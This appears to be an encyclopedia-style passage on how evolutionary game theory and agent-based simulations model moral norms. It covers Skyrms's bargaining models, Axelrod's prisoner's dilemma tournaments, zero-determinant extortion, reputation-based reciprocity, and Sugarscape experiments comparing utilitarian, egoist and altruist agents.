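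Later work has looked for reasons why "owner keeps" would spread rather than "intruder keeps". One argument is that an agent displaced under "intruder keeps" becomes the next intruder and can take the resource straight back, so nobody holds it long enough to benefit. In a 2007 model of private property, the economist Herbert Gintis combined the hawk-dove game with a contest of endurance to explain why people value a thing more once they have it. He treated this tendency as a form of respect for property that needs no court to enforce it.

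### Explaining a norm and justifying it

Critics have questioned whether these models explain human norms and what would follow if they did. D'Arms and colleagues propose three tests for such an explanation. The game should resemble situations that people often faced, the result should survive changes in the starting conditions and assumptions, and the account should not depend on one particular mechanism, such as genes. They think Skyrms's model does worse on the last two than he supposed. Skyrms held that the details of the process hardly matter, because any process that increases the more successful rules will keep an equal split in place. But the details determine who meets whom. Relatives may well share a rule and also meet often. People who choose their rule by calculation have no such tendency to meet others who share it, and among modest partners they would learn to be greedy.

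In *Games Social Animals Play*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1999) doubts that our ancestors played anything like divide-the-cake, because one party was usually stronger and could take what it wanted. The game also requires something to deprive both players when they claim too much. If that is a third party with the power to enforce the rule, Kitcher asks why it would not take the whole cake. He thinks coalitions came first. In his account, weak animals team up against strong ones, and onlookers remember who was reliable and undemanding. A weak animal may do best by accepting poor terms, because others will then pick it as a partner more often. Skyrms had conceded in his book that he knew of no good account of how coalitions form.

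In defence of the models, Skyrms argues that the bargaining game applies quite generally to social exchange and is at least as important as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract. D'Arms and colleagues themselves suggest a looser reading without a referee, in which the food spoils while two parties argue over it, or they fight until it is no longer worth having. Harms and Skyrms (2007) defend simplicity by arguing that intuition fails with systems this complex, so progress has to start from simple, typical cases. *Explaining the social contract* (2001) accepts that the results are highly sensitive to the process being modelled, and proposes to get robust results by simulating the kinds of population in which human ancestors lived. That seems the right response to the dispute about partners, because more mathematics cannot settle it without evidence about who dealt with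 whom.

Even a realistic model would explain only behaviour. Kitcher points out that selection may drive out a greedy newcomer without anyone resenting it, whereas resenting people who take more than their share is part of having a concept of justice. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, agrees that the models explain behaviour but not psychology, and proposes a method that combines them with empirical evidence. In her main example, guilt, researchers first establish from evidence what guilt makes people do. They then use models to find the conditions under which such behaviour would be advantageous, and go back to the evidence to refine the account.

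Barrett and colleagues state that Skyrms aims to explain our ethical intuitions, not to justify them. They add that many people would not regard an equal split as just if one party needed the resource more or had done more to produce it. According to Skyrms (2017), traditional contract theorists ask what rational, reasonable people would have agreed to in setting up an ideal society. An answer to that question could give someone a reason to accept a norm, but an account of how the norm spread does not.

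A norm can become common and stable in these models without being right. Otherwise, the half-greedy, half-modest society would be just whenever history happened to lead there, and "intruder keeps" would be as good a principle as "owner keeps". But people who already have a reason to want a norm can use the models to learn what it would take to keep it. Someone who favours equal division learns from Skyrms that a fairly weak tendency for fair dealers to meet one another is enough to protect it, and from D'Arms and colleagues that this protection weakens if greedy dealers can choose their partners too.

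## Computer tournaments and the record of reciprocity

When the same partners meet repeatedly, there are far too many possible rules to compare on paper. In 1979 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as computer programs and played the programs against one another, as he recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

Fourteen entries came from five disciplines, and Axelrod added a program that moved at random. Every program played every other program, and a copy of itself, in matches of 200 moves. On each move, a program earned 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and none for cooperating with a defector. A program's score was its average number of points per match, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 each, and two that always defected would get 200. The winner, with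 504, was tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move.

Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. The contestants included professors and a ten-year-old hobbyist, and they no longer knew how long a match would last. Each pair played five matches of between 63 and 308 moves, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Anyone could have submitted tit-for-tat, but only Rapoport did, and he won again.

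### Winning without beating anyone

Tit-for-tat cannot score more than its partner in a match, because it never defects first and never defects more often than its partner. It won overall by scoring highly in matches that it drew or narrowly lost.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) An entry called Downing estimated how its partner reacted to each of its moves and defected if the partner seemed not to react. It began by assuming that partners would not react, so it opened with two defections. Friedman, an entry that never forgave a defection, beat Downing by 207 points to 202. Tit-for-tat punished Downing's defections but went back to cooperating as soon as Downing did, and they drew with 597 points each.

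Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect, and it is also retaliatory, forgiving and clear. The evidence for niceness is strong. In the first tournament the eight nice programs all scored between 472 and 504, and the best of the others scored 401. (He counted a program as nice if it defected first only in the last couple of moves.)

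Forgiveness has a more mixed record. A program that defects only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it finished 24th. One of its opponents, Tester, defected on every other move against programs that tolerated this, so it never triggered retaliation from Maynard Smith's entry. Tester finished 46th because many other programs retaliated.

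Axelrod then simulated further tournaments in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score, as in the replicator dynamics. An exploitative entry called Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, gained ground for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct too. Tit-for-tat was then the most common program and was still growing the fastest. The simulation included no new rules, so it could not show whether tit-for-tat would resist an invader that nobody had submitted.

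Axelrod used mathematics to work out when a newcomer with a different strategy could outscore agents playing tit-for-tat. Let *w* be the probability that the game continues after each move. Two tit-for-tat agents each earn 3 per move, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Against tit-for-tat, a newcomer that always defects earns 5 on the first move and 1 on each later move, which is no better than that total if *w* is at least 1/2. A newcomer that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, which is no better if *w* is at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither of these strategies can beat tit-for-tat, no other strategy can.

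"Always defect" also resists any lone newcomer, but it is vulnerable to small groups. If *w* is 0.9, defectors earn 10 points with each other over a whole game. A tit-for-tat agent earns 9 with a defector and 30 with its own kind, so it outscores the defectors if more than one in 21 of its meetings are with its own kind. Unconditional cooperators in one-off games needed one in three of their meetings to be with their own kind.

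This kind of stability is weaker than evolutionary stability. An agent that always cooperates earns exactly as much among tit-for-tat agents as they do, so selection does not remove it. If enough such agents accumulate by chance, defectors can return and exploit them.

### One accidental defection

Axelrod's programs always made the move their rules specified. Suppose that two agents, A and B, are cooperating, and A defects by mistake on move 2. The table shows what happens if both play tit-for-tat, and if both play a rule called win-stay lose-shift. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and A's move and points are listed first.

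| Move | Tit-for-tat | Points | Win-stay lose-shift | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D, C | 5, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |

On move 3, B follows tit-for-tat and copies A's mistake, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles on move 4 and keep taking turns to punish each other, averaging 2.5 points instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the agent due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating, but if the agent due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, in the long run a tit-for-tat pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes and averages 2.25 points, the same as two agents that choose their moves by coin toss.

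In the first tournament, an entry called Joss played tit-for-tat but defected 10% of the time after its partner had cooperated. In the match that Axelrod prints, two of these defections, on moves 6 and 25, were enough to lock both programs into mutual defection for the rest of the game. Joss won by 241 to 236, but each could have scored 600. Axelrod suggested returning only "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" to dampen such cycles of retaliation.

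Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with some fixed probability *g*. If *g* is too high, partners can exploit it. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points from the defection (5 instead of 3), but has a 1 − *g* chance of facing retaliation, which loses it 3 points. The partner gains nothing on average as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be as high as one third. At that level, a mistaken defection between two generous agents leads to an average of two retaliations before one of them forgives. At Axelrod's one tenth, it leads to an average of nine.

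Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. In the table, A's mistake earns 5, so A defects again, while B gets nothing and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. But the rule is lenient with persistent defectors, cooperating with them on every other move. It also exploits agents that always cooperate, because if it defects against one by accident, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting. A reader who judged these rules as moral codes would probably not want this one, although it corrects mistakes quickly.

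Knight and colleagues replayed the second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would come out wrong. Average cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and many programs from the middle of the rankings rose to the top. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than tit-for-tat's 70%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a little unfair to the original entrants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected mistakes.

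### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that simple rules can force a partner to accept an unfair share, which researchers had generally assumed to be impossible for three decades. Their "zero-determinant" strategies depend only on the previous round, yet they can fix the partner's long-run score or tie the two players' scores together by a formula.

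An extortionate strategy claims a multiple of whatever its partner gains. Call a player's surplus its average payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The agent below makes its own surplus three times its partner's:

| Last round (agent, partner) | Chance that the agent cooperates next | Change from last round | Agent's surplus minus 3 × partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
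| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the agent's chance of cooperating next, with 1 subtracted if it has just cooperated. In a long game the agent must switch to cooperation about as often as it switches away, so the values in this column average out to zero. Each entry in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so that column also averages zero, whatever the partner does. The agent's surplus is therefore three times its partner's.

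A partner that always cooperates with the extortioner earns 1.91 points per move, while the extortioner earns 3.73. The partner has no better reply, because its surplus can grow only if the extortioner's grows three times as much. Press and Dyson conclude that an opponent that simply adapts to raise its own score will give in to the extortion.

Extortion nevertheless does badly under selection in large populations. Two extortioners cannot each have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so they earn 1 each. An extortioner also earns 1 against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat equalises the scores. Tit-for-tat agents earn 3 with each other, so an extortioner among them falls far behind. An extortioner never scores less than its opponent, which protects it in a population of two but not in a large one, where its rivals earn most of their points against other agents.

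Extortioners can still help to end a period of universal defection. In a population of defectors they do no worse than the others, so a few may accumulate by chance. Once they are common, an agent that always cooperates earns 1.91 to their 1. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds that in large populations they serve as a temporary step from selfishness towards cooperation. *The Art of War* reports that extortioners, though generally unstable, can succeed if they recognise their own kind and treat it differently.

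Generous zero-determinant strategies instead use the 3 points of mutual cooperation as their baseline. If the players fall short of 3, the generous agent bears the larger share of the shortfall. Two such agents therefore earn 3 each. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from a later tournament on zero-determinant strategies to those from Axelrod's second tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first with 2.834 points per move. Tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812, and the other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

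Experiments with human players have produced conflicting results. In an experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous programs did. People withheld some of their cooperation, which lowered their own payoffs and lowered the extortioner's even more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity in longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners in those games averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Willingness to punish may therefore depend on how long the game lasts and on whether people think their opponent is human.

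### How much the entrants and the format mattered

Rapoport and colleagues tested whether tit-for-tat's first victory depended on the format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final, using the original scores. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat reached the final most often (42.1% of the time) but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. The original runner-up won 30.0%, and the program originally in sixth place won 24.8%.

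The margins in those finals were tiny. Against the eight nice programs, the original sixth-placed entry scored 4,794 points and tit-for-tat scored 4,790. The two frequent winners each beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the score that results when a program defects on the last two of 200 moves. Axelrod's second tournament removed this opportunity by hiding the length of the match. The top eight programs, all nice, won 99.7% of the simulated tournaments, so the re-analysis weakens the case for tit-for-tat much more than the case for niceness.

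Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of matches won, as most sports do. Tit-for-tat won none and came last, and the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one. This criterion seems a poor fit for a social dilemma, because a program that always defects can never lose a match, so counting wins rewards the behaviour that leaves both players worse off. Rapoport and colleagues have a stronger objection to the payoffs. Axelrod used a single set of payoffs and gave no reason for choosing it, and they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

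Chance also affected the results. Knight and colleagues restored the original code for the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat with ways to escape feuds, won 31%. The original runner-up fell to 12th after they corrected a bug in its code. They then added newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 61% with three and 75% with four. It is hard to displace as winner while most of the field consists of the original entries, many of which were designed to cooperate with it.

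Tit-for-tat loses its lead in a more varied field. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never won. Strategies trained by computer for the purpose took the top places. Trained strategies again took most of the top places when Knight and colleagues combined the library with Axelrod's entries, for a total of 272 strategies. The best of Axelrod's entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. The leading strategies cooperated with one another and seemed to exploit weaker programs. They had also practised against much of the field, which Axelrod's entrants could not do.

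Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every type of tournament. Their advice partly matches Axelrod's. Successful strategies reciprocate, are generous when mistakes are common, and are nice when mistakes are uncommon. But they are also a little envious and can be clever, whereas Axelrod had praised tit-for-tat for being neither.

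### Whose points count

These tournaments are a demanding test of conditional cooperation, since dozens of people who knew about tit-for-tat tried to outscore it and failed. They test rules with other aims much less well, because each program is ranked only by its own points.

In the published scores from the first tournament, matches involving tit-for-tat produced an average of 1,011 points for the two players combined, out of a possible 1,200. This was more than any other entry's matches produced. A utilitarian agent, which always cooperates in this game, would have averaged at least 1,110. Each of its moves produces a joint payoff of 5 or 6, so every match would have produced at least 1,000 points, and its matches with the nice programs would have produced almost 1,200. But it would have scored almost nothing itself against Downing, which defects against any partner that does not react.

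Axelrod replies that unconditional cooperation rewards exploiters, who go on to harm others, and so leaves the rest of the community to reform them. This harm cannot appear in a single tournament, because programs carry nothing over from one match to the next, but it did appear in his replay while the program Harrington was becoming more common. A utilitarian who looks several generations ahead therefore has a reason to punish exploiters.

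Tit-for-tat does remarkably well by an egalitarian standard, although it was not designed to produce equality. It can never trail its partner by more than 5 points in a match, and even in its low-scoring matches with Joss it averaged 225 points to Joss's 230. However, an entry that gave up points to help the weakest programs would only have lowered its own rank.

### Reputation

Axelrod's programs could respond only to what a partner had done to them. In indirect reciprocity, agents respond to what a partner has done to others, so they can cooperate even if they never meet twice. In the usual model, a donor can give up *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. Onlookers then label the donor good or bad.

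Under the simplest norm, image scoring, helping earns a good name and refusing earns a bad one. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) notes that this norm is flawed because it treats punishing a cheat the same as exploiting an honest agent. If Ana refuses to help Ben, a known cheat, she gets a bad name. Carl then refuses to help Ana and gets one too. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later models showed image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents make mistakes.

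Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for norms that can sustain cooperation and found eight, now called the "leading eight". All of them give a good name to anyone who helps a good recipient and a bad name to anyone who refuses to. They also let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing their good name, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment. They differ in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who either helps or refuses a bad recipient. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight norms.

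These norms are closer to ordinary morality than tit-for-tat is, because they judge an act by whether its target deserved it. They are easy to sustain when everyone knows everyone's reputation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, all eight are stable if agents give the future a weight greater than *c*/*b*, which is one third when helping costs 1 and brings 3. Learning agents that began by always defecting could reach any of the eight. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) have since identified every norm that is evolutionarily stable when reputations are shared, including when agents make errors, in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

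Problems arise when observers disagree. Suppose Dana misses one of Ben's misdeeds and still thinks he is good. When Ana refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is a cheat, Dana believes Ana has wronged an innocent man and judges her to be bad. Dana then refuses to help Ana, and anyone who thinks well of Ana thinks less of Dana. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight are no longer stable when agents sometimes misperceive what others do. Even when one of them evolves, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably. Josef Tkadlec, one of the team, says in *Communication is key for cooperation in society, study finds* that under some of the norms a single disagreement could split a population into two hostile camps. Under others the population could recover, but sometimes only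 slowly.

One repair is to replace the two labels with a scale, so that a single misjudged act lowers someone's standing without turning a good name into a bad one. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) found that this can make cooperation stable again. Agents can also stop listening to others. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Once outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it and rely only on their own experience of each partner, as the programs in Axelrod's tournaments did.

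## Agent-based societies that follow ethical theories

Axelrod's entrants wrote programs to score points, and few of the programs represented a moral theory. Other researchers start with a named theory and program agents to act on it. An early example is Vincent Wiegel's SophoLab, a software laboratory for philosophical questions, which compared act utilitarianism with rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow whatever rules would do the most good if everyone followed them. According to *Ethics, Prosperity, and Society*, Mascaro and colleagues' book *Evolving Ethics* (2010) instead used utilitarianism to judge the effects of altruism, rape and abortion in simulations where agents passed their traits on to the next generation.

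### Bentham's calculus on a grid

Nathaniel Kremer-Herman of Seattle University and colleagues have run a series of experiments in Sugarscape with most of its optional features switched on. Cells hold sugar and spice, which grow back over time. Agents use up both at every step, starve if they run out, and live for at most 100 steps. They can also reproduce, trade, lend, catch diseases and kill. An agent can attack only poorer members of other tribes. The attacker always wins and takes a limited amount of the victim's stock, and the rest is lost.

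Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, replaced Sugarscape's usual rule of moving to the richest cell with the "hedonic calculus" of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Before moving, an agent looks at each cell it could reach and estimates how much happiness the move would bring to every nearby agent it affects, including itself. It then picks the cell with the highest total. Happiness here means gains in sugar and spice, and the estimate for each agent is

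certainty × nearness in time × (present reward + ½ × expected future reward)

Each reward is the sum of its intensity and duration, multiplied by its "extent", Bentham's term for how many people an act affects.

One more number turns this calculus into three theories. An agent's selfishness factor, *s*, multiplies its own happiness, and 1 − *s* multiplies everyone else's. A utilitarian has an *s* of 0.5, so it counts everyone equally. An altruist has an *s* of 0 and an egoist has an *s* of 1. Suppose an agent with one neighbour can reach three cells:

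| Cell | Agent's happiness | Neighbour's happiness | Altruist's score | Utilitarian's score | Egoist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 6 | −5 | −5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Modest | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bare | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The egoist takes the rich cell, the utilitarian takes the modest one, and the altruist takes the bare one and goes hungry so that its neighbour can gain a little.

Kremer-Herman and Gupta, in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, tried every level of selfishness from 0% to 100% on the same 100 random starting maps. All 250 agents in a run had the same level, and each run lasted 5,000 steps, or at least 50 lifetimes. The table gives the percentage of societies that died out, ended no larger than they began, or grew:

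| Selfishness | Extinct | No larger | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.0 | 2.0 | 31.0 |
| 1–5% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 76–80% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| 81–85% | 5.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 |
| 86–90% | 21.0 | 1.8 | 77.2 |
| 91–95% | 56.0 | 1.6 | 42.4 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 2.0 | 36.0 |

Most societies that were purely selfless or purely selfish collapsed. Kremer-Herman and Gupta give the successful range as 10% to 80% greedy, but in their table it begins at 1%.

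That jump between 0% and 1% suggests that concern for others did not cause the altruists' collapse. In the example above, an agent that gives itself 1% of the weight still chooses the bare cell, which scores 0.96 against 0.02 for the modest one. A weight of 1% changes an agent's choice only when its neighbours have almost nothing at stake. When they have nothing at stake, every cell scores zero for a pure altruist, so it has no reason to prefer food to bare ground. Kremer-Herman and Gupta similarly observe that altruists sacrificed themselves even when nobody took advantage of it. The collapse is good evidence against giving one's own life no weight, but only weak evidence against putting other people first.

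Egoist societies failed because of violence. Agents start in random places, many of them poor in resources, and an agent can gain more by killing a neighbour than by gathering food. Kremer-Herman and his colleagues call this opening phase the "murderous period". Some egoist societies recovered from it on favourable maps.

The results are much less informative about the middle of the range, where they can hardly distinguish Bentham's equal weighting from a strong bias toward oneself or others. Every utilitarian society survived, but so did about 99% of those that were 5% or 75% selfish.

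### What counted as success

Kremer-Herman and colleagues compared the three theories and the default greedy rule on 500 starting maps. Utilitarian populations settled at more than three times the size of the others, and their members lived longer. However, these populations had lower average wealth and, after the opening phase, a higher death rate.

Average wealth was higher in egoist and altruist societies because so many of their members had died, which left more for the survivors. Ranking societies by wealth per head therefore favors the ones that lost most of their people. Ranking them by total wealth reverses the order, but total wealth mostly depends on population size.

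The death rate reflects a familiar objection to utilitarianism. The calculation counts the unhappiness of an agent that is about to starve, but its neighbours' gains can outweigh it. Kremer-Herman and colleagues call this scenario unsettling and acknowledge it as a key criticism of the theory. Utilitarian agents can also kill if the calculation favours it. A rights-based agent would refuse regardless of the result, but none of these experiments includes one. The three theories they compare differ only in how selfish they make an agent.

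The egoists' failure rate also depends heavily on how well violence pays. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, varied the number of tribes, which determines how many targets an agent has, and the maximum loot from a killing. They also gave some greedy societies a basic income of one sugar and one spice per agent at each step. The table shows how many of 200 societies died out:

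| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

One extra unit of loot raised the number of extinctions among greedy societies with three tribes from 71 to 157. The claim that selfish societies usually collapse therefore holds only in worlds where robbery is profitable enough. The utilitarian result is much more robust, since no utilitarian society died out under any of the four settings.

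In the mildest setting, the basic income prevented almost as many extinctions as utilitarian agents did. With four tribes and the lower loot, societies with a basic income also grew larger than utilitarian ones, though fewer of them survived. They probably grew larger because free food makes it easier to have children. A change in the environment can thus partly substitute for a moral rule, at least until the loot from violence becomes too large.

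### Changing greed and mixed societies

Agents in these experiments keep the same level of selfishness for life. In 2025, Kremer-Herman and Jiang, in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, let it change. At the end of each turn, an agent works out how many steps it could survive on its current stock. If that number has fallen since the last turn, the agent becomes one percentage point more selfish. Otherwise it becomes one point less selfish. The number of extinctions, again out of 200 societies, changed as follows:

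| Starting rule | Fixed selfishness | Adjustable selfishness |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 83 | 61 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 13 |
| Egoist | 89 | 26 |

Letting agents adjust their weighting helped the altruist and egoist societies and slightly hurt the utilitarian ones. Agents that started as egoists became much less selfish during the murderous period and later settled at an average of about 52%, close to Bentham's equal weighting. The societies with fixed weightings also did better than in 2024. Fewer than half of the altruist and egoist ones died out in these runs, which used a later version of the software, so the finding that such societies mostly collapse does not hold across versions.

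The adjustable altruists ended up about 25% selfish on average, well inside the safe range, yet 61 of their societies died out. Kremer-Herman and Jiang think the agents adjusted too slowly, with selfishness rising to only about 5% in the murderous period. But societies with selfishness fixed at 1% to 5% almost always survived. Another possible explanation is that adjustable altruists become less selfish again as soon as their stock stops shrinking, so many may have been at exactly zero selfishness, the only disastrous setting, when hard times came.

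In all of these societies, the agents at least start out following the same principle. The 2025 study of conflict opens with the problem of agents from different designers who follow different principles, but it leaves mixing greedy and cooperative agents to future work. The evidence on mixtures comes from Kremer-Herman and colleagues, who varied the initial share of utilitarians among egoists from 0% to 100%. Societies grew more than half the time when utilitarians made up at least 40% of the starting population. At 60%, they grew about three quarters of the time, and outcomes became much more predictable.

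These figures for whole societies show that a society can do fairly well with a large minority of egoists. The study does not report how utilitarians and egoists fared compared with each other, or what share of the population each had at the end. The utilitarians may have prospered, or the egoists may have lived off them. Sugarscape agents have children, so a version in which children inherited their parents' theory could test whether utilitarianism spreads.

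### Stealing, donating and a good name

*Ethics, Prosperity, and Society*, by Hegde, Agarwal and Rao (2020), compares different types of agent within one population. The agents live on a grid and usually play a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, in which they can cooperate to any degree from 0 to 1. An agent that cooperates fully loses 2 points, and its partner gains 5. In 5% of interactions, an agent can instead give 20 points to a neighbour or steal 20 from one.

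The main type, the "virtue agent", has a fixed probability of donating rather than stealing, called its level of ethics. It donates to a poor neighbour it thinks well of, and steals from a rich one it thinks badly of. 80% of the population hear about each donation or theft and revise their opinion of the agent. In the ordinary game, a virtue agent cooperates more with partners its neighbours think well of.

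In a population with five levels of ethics, from 10% to 90%, the thieves were richer at first. The ethical agents overtook them after 165 rounds when opinions changed slowly, and after 54 when opinions changed quickly. By round 1,500, wealth rose steeply with the level of ethics. Part of this result follows from the model's design, in which theft ruins an agent's reputation and so loses it cooperation. The simulation is more useful for showing how long theft stays profitable before other agents learn of it.

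Hegde and colleagues also varied how strongly society reacts to good and bad deeds. Under "negativity bias", a theft lowers an agent's reputation by more than a donation raises it, and under "positivity bias" the reverse is true. If a theft lowers reputation by 0.03 and a donation raises it by 0.01, an agent must donate more than 75% of the time for its reputation to improve in the long run, ignoring the smaller effects of ordinary play. Swapping the two numbers lowers the threshold to 25%.

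These thresholds explain the curves in the study. Under negativity bias, wealth and reputation rise steeply only among agents that are already quite ethical, so a habitual thief gains little by reforming slightly. Under positivity bias, the steep rise occurs among the least ethical agents, so they benefit from small improvements. Hegde and colleagues conclude that rewarding good deeds may give people a stronger incentive to be ethical than punishing bad ones.

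The evidence for this is indirect, because no agent in the simulation changes how ethical it is. The lower threshold also means that, under positivity bias, an agent that steals six times out of ten still earns a good reputation, and agents above the threshold have little incentive to improve. Hegde and colleagues acknowledge that such agents might become less ethical. Generous praise seems to work best for reforming habitual thieves, but harsh blame holds respectable agents to a higher standard.

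A theft in this model moves 20 points from one agent to another and leaves the total unchanged. A utilitarian who looked only at the immediate result would not object to it, so Hegde and colleagues judge donations and thefts by virtue ethics alone. But theft lowers the total later by reducing cooperation. When they added 10 virtue agents to 90 that mostly stole, total wealth rose steeply as those 10 became more ethical.

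The simulation also included tit-for-tat, adapted to donate where it would normally cooperate and steal where it would normally defect. It ended up richer than even the virtue agents that donated 90% of the time, although those agents had a better reputation.

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) tried to capture more of what Aristotle meant by virtue than a model that treats each virtue as a fixed probability does. His agents must balance cooperation against self-interest in a shared environment called BridgeWorld. Artificial neural networks represent their virtues as dispositions to act in certain ways, which the agents refine through experience, according to whether their actions bring them closer to *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. Stenseke reports that the agents learned to deal with cooperation problems. Defining virtues by the goal they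 serve avoids the circular idea that virtues are whatever traits virtuous people have. But it also means that the programmer's definition of flourishing determines which traits count as virtues, so changing that definition could make a vice count as a virtue.

### Efficient givers and fixed-share givers

*The paradox of effective altruism*, a 2024 study by the economists Tomasz Kopczewski and Iana Okhrimenko, compares a utilitarian rule, effective altruism, with a deontological one, tithing. Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good. Tithing is the religious custom of giving away a tenth of one's income.

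In each round, every agent receives a random number of tokens between 10 and 100 and meets a new partner. The program also draws two numbers between 1 and 10, which are the same for everyone in that round. One is the value of a token an agent keeps, and the other is the value of a token it passes to its partner. If a kept token is worth 3 points and a passed token is worth 8, an agent that passes 20 tokens loses 60 points and its partner gains 160.

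The study has three types of agent:

- Deontological altruists pass a fixed share of their tokens, whatever the two values are.
- Effective altruists pass everything when a passed token is worth more than a kept one, and otherwise pass nothing.
- Random givers pass a random number of tokens, as a benchmark.

Kopczewski and Okhrimenko ran the simulation 100 times, with 1,000 members of each type and eight rounds per run. They also varied how large an advantage effective altruists require before they give. The mix of types never changes, so there is no selection.

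In uniform populations, the effective altruists were the richest, but inequality grew among them and shrank among the fixed-share givers. This happened because an agent that gives away half its tokens and receives half of its partner's combines two random endowments, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. An effective altruist ends each round with the proceeds of only one endowment, its own or its partner's. In an earlier version where everyone started with the same number of tokens, the effective altruists had the lowest inequality.

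Kopczewski and Okhrimenko report that when all three types lived together, the effective altruists did worse than fixed-share givers who gave away 1%, 20% or 50%. Even when the fixed-share givers gave away 70%, about half of the effective altruists were worse off than them. The paper concludes that a society of effective altruists is "the most anti-egalitarian and the least robust".

The rules are simple enough to check by hand. If the two values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10, each averages 5.5, the higher of the two averages 7, and the lower averages 4. An agent's tokens then produce these average values per token:

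| Rule | Value to the giver | Value to the partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Gives 10% | 4.95 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Gives 50% | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruist | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

Because partners are random, every agent can expect to receive the same amount from others, whatever its own rule. Types therefore differ only in what they keep. A tithing agent ends up ahead of an effective altruist because it gives away far less, so its success does little to recommend tithing. Kopczewski and Okhrimenko make the same point about agents that give 1%, whose success they call unsurprising because the strategy is "predatory".

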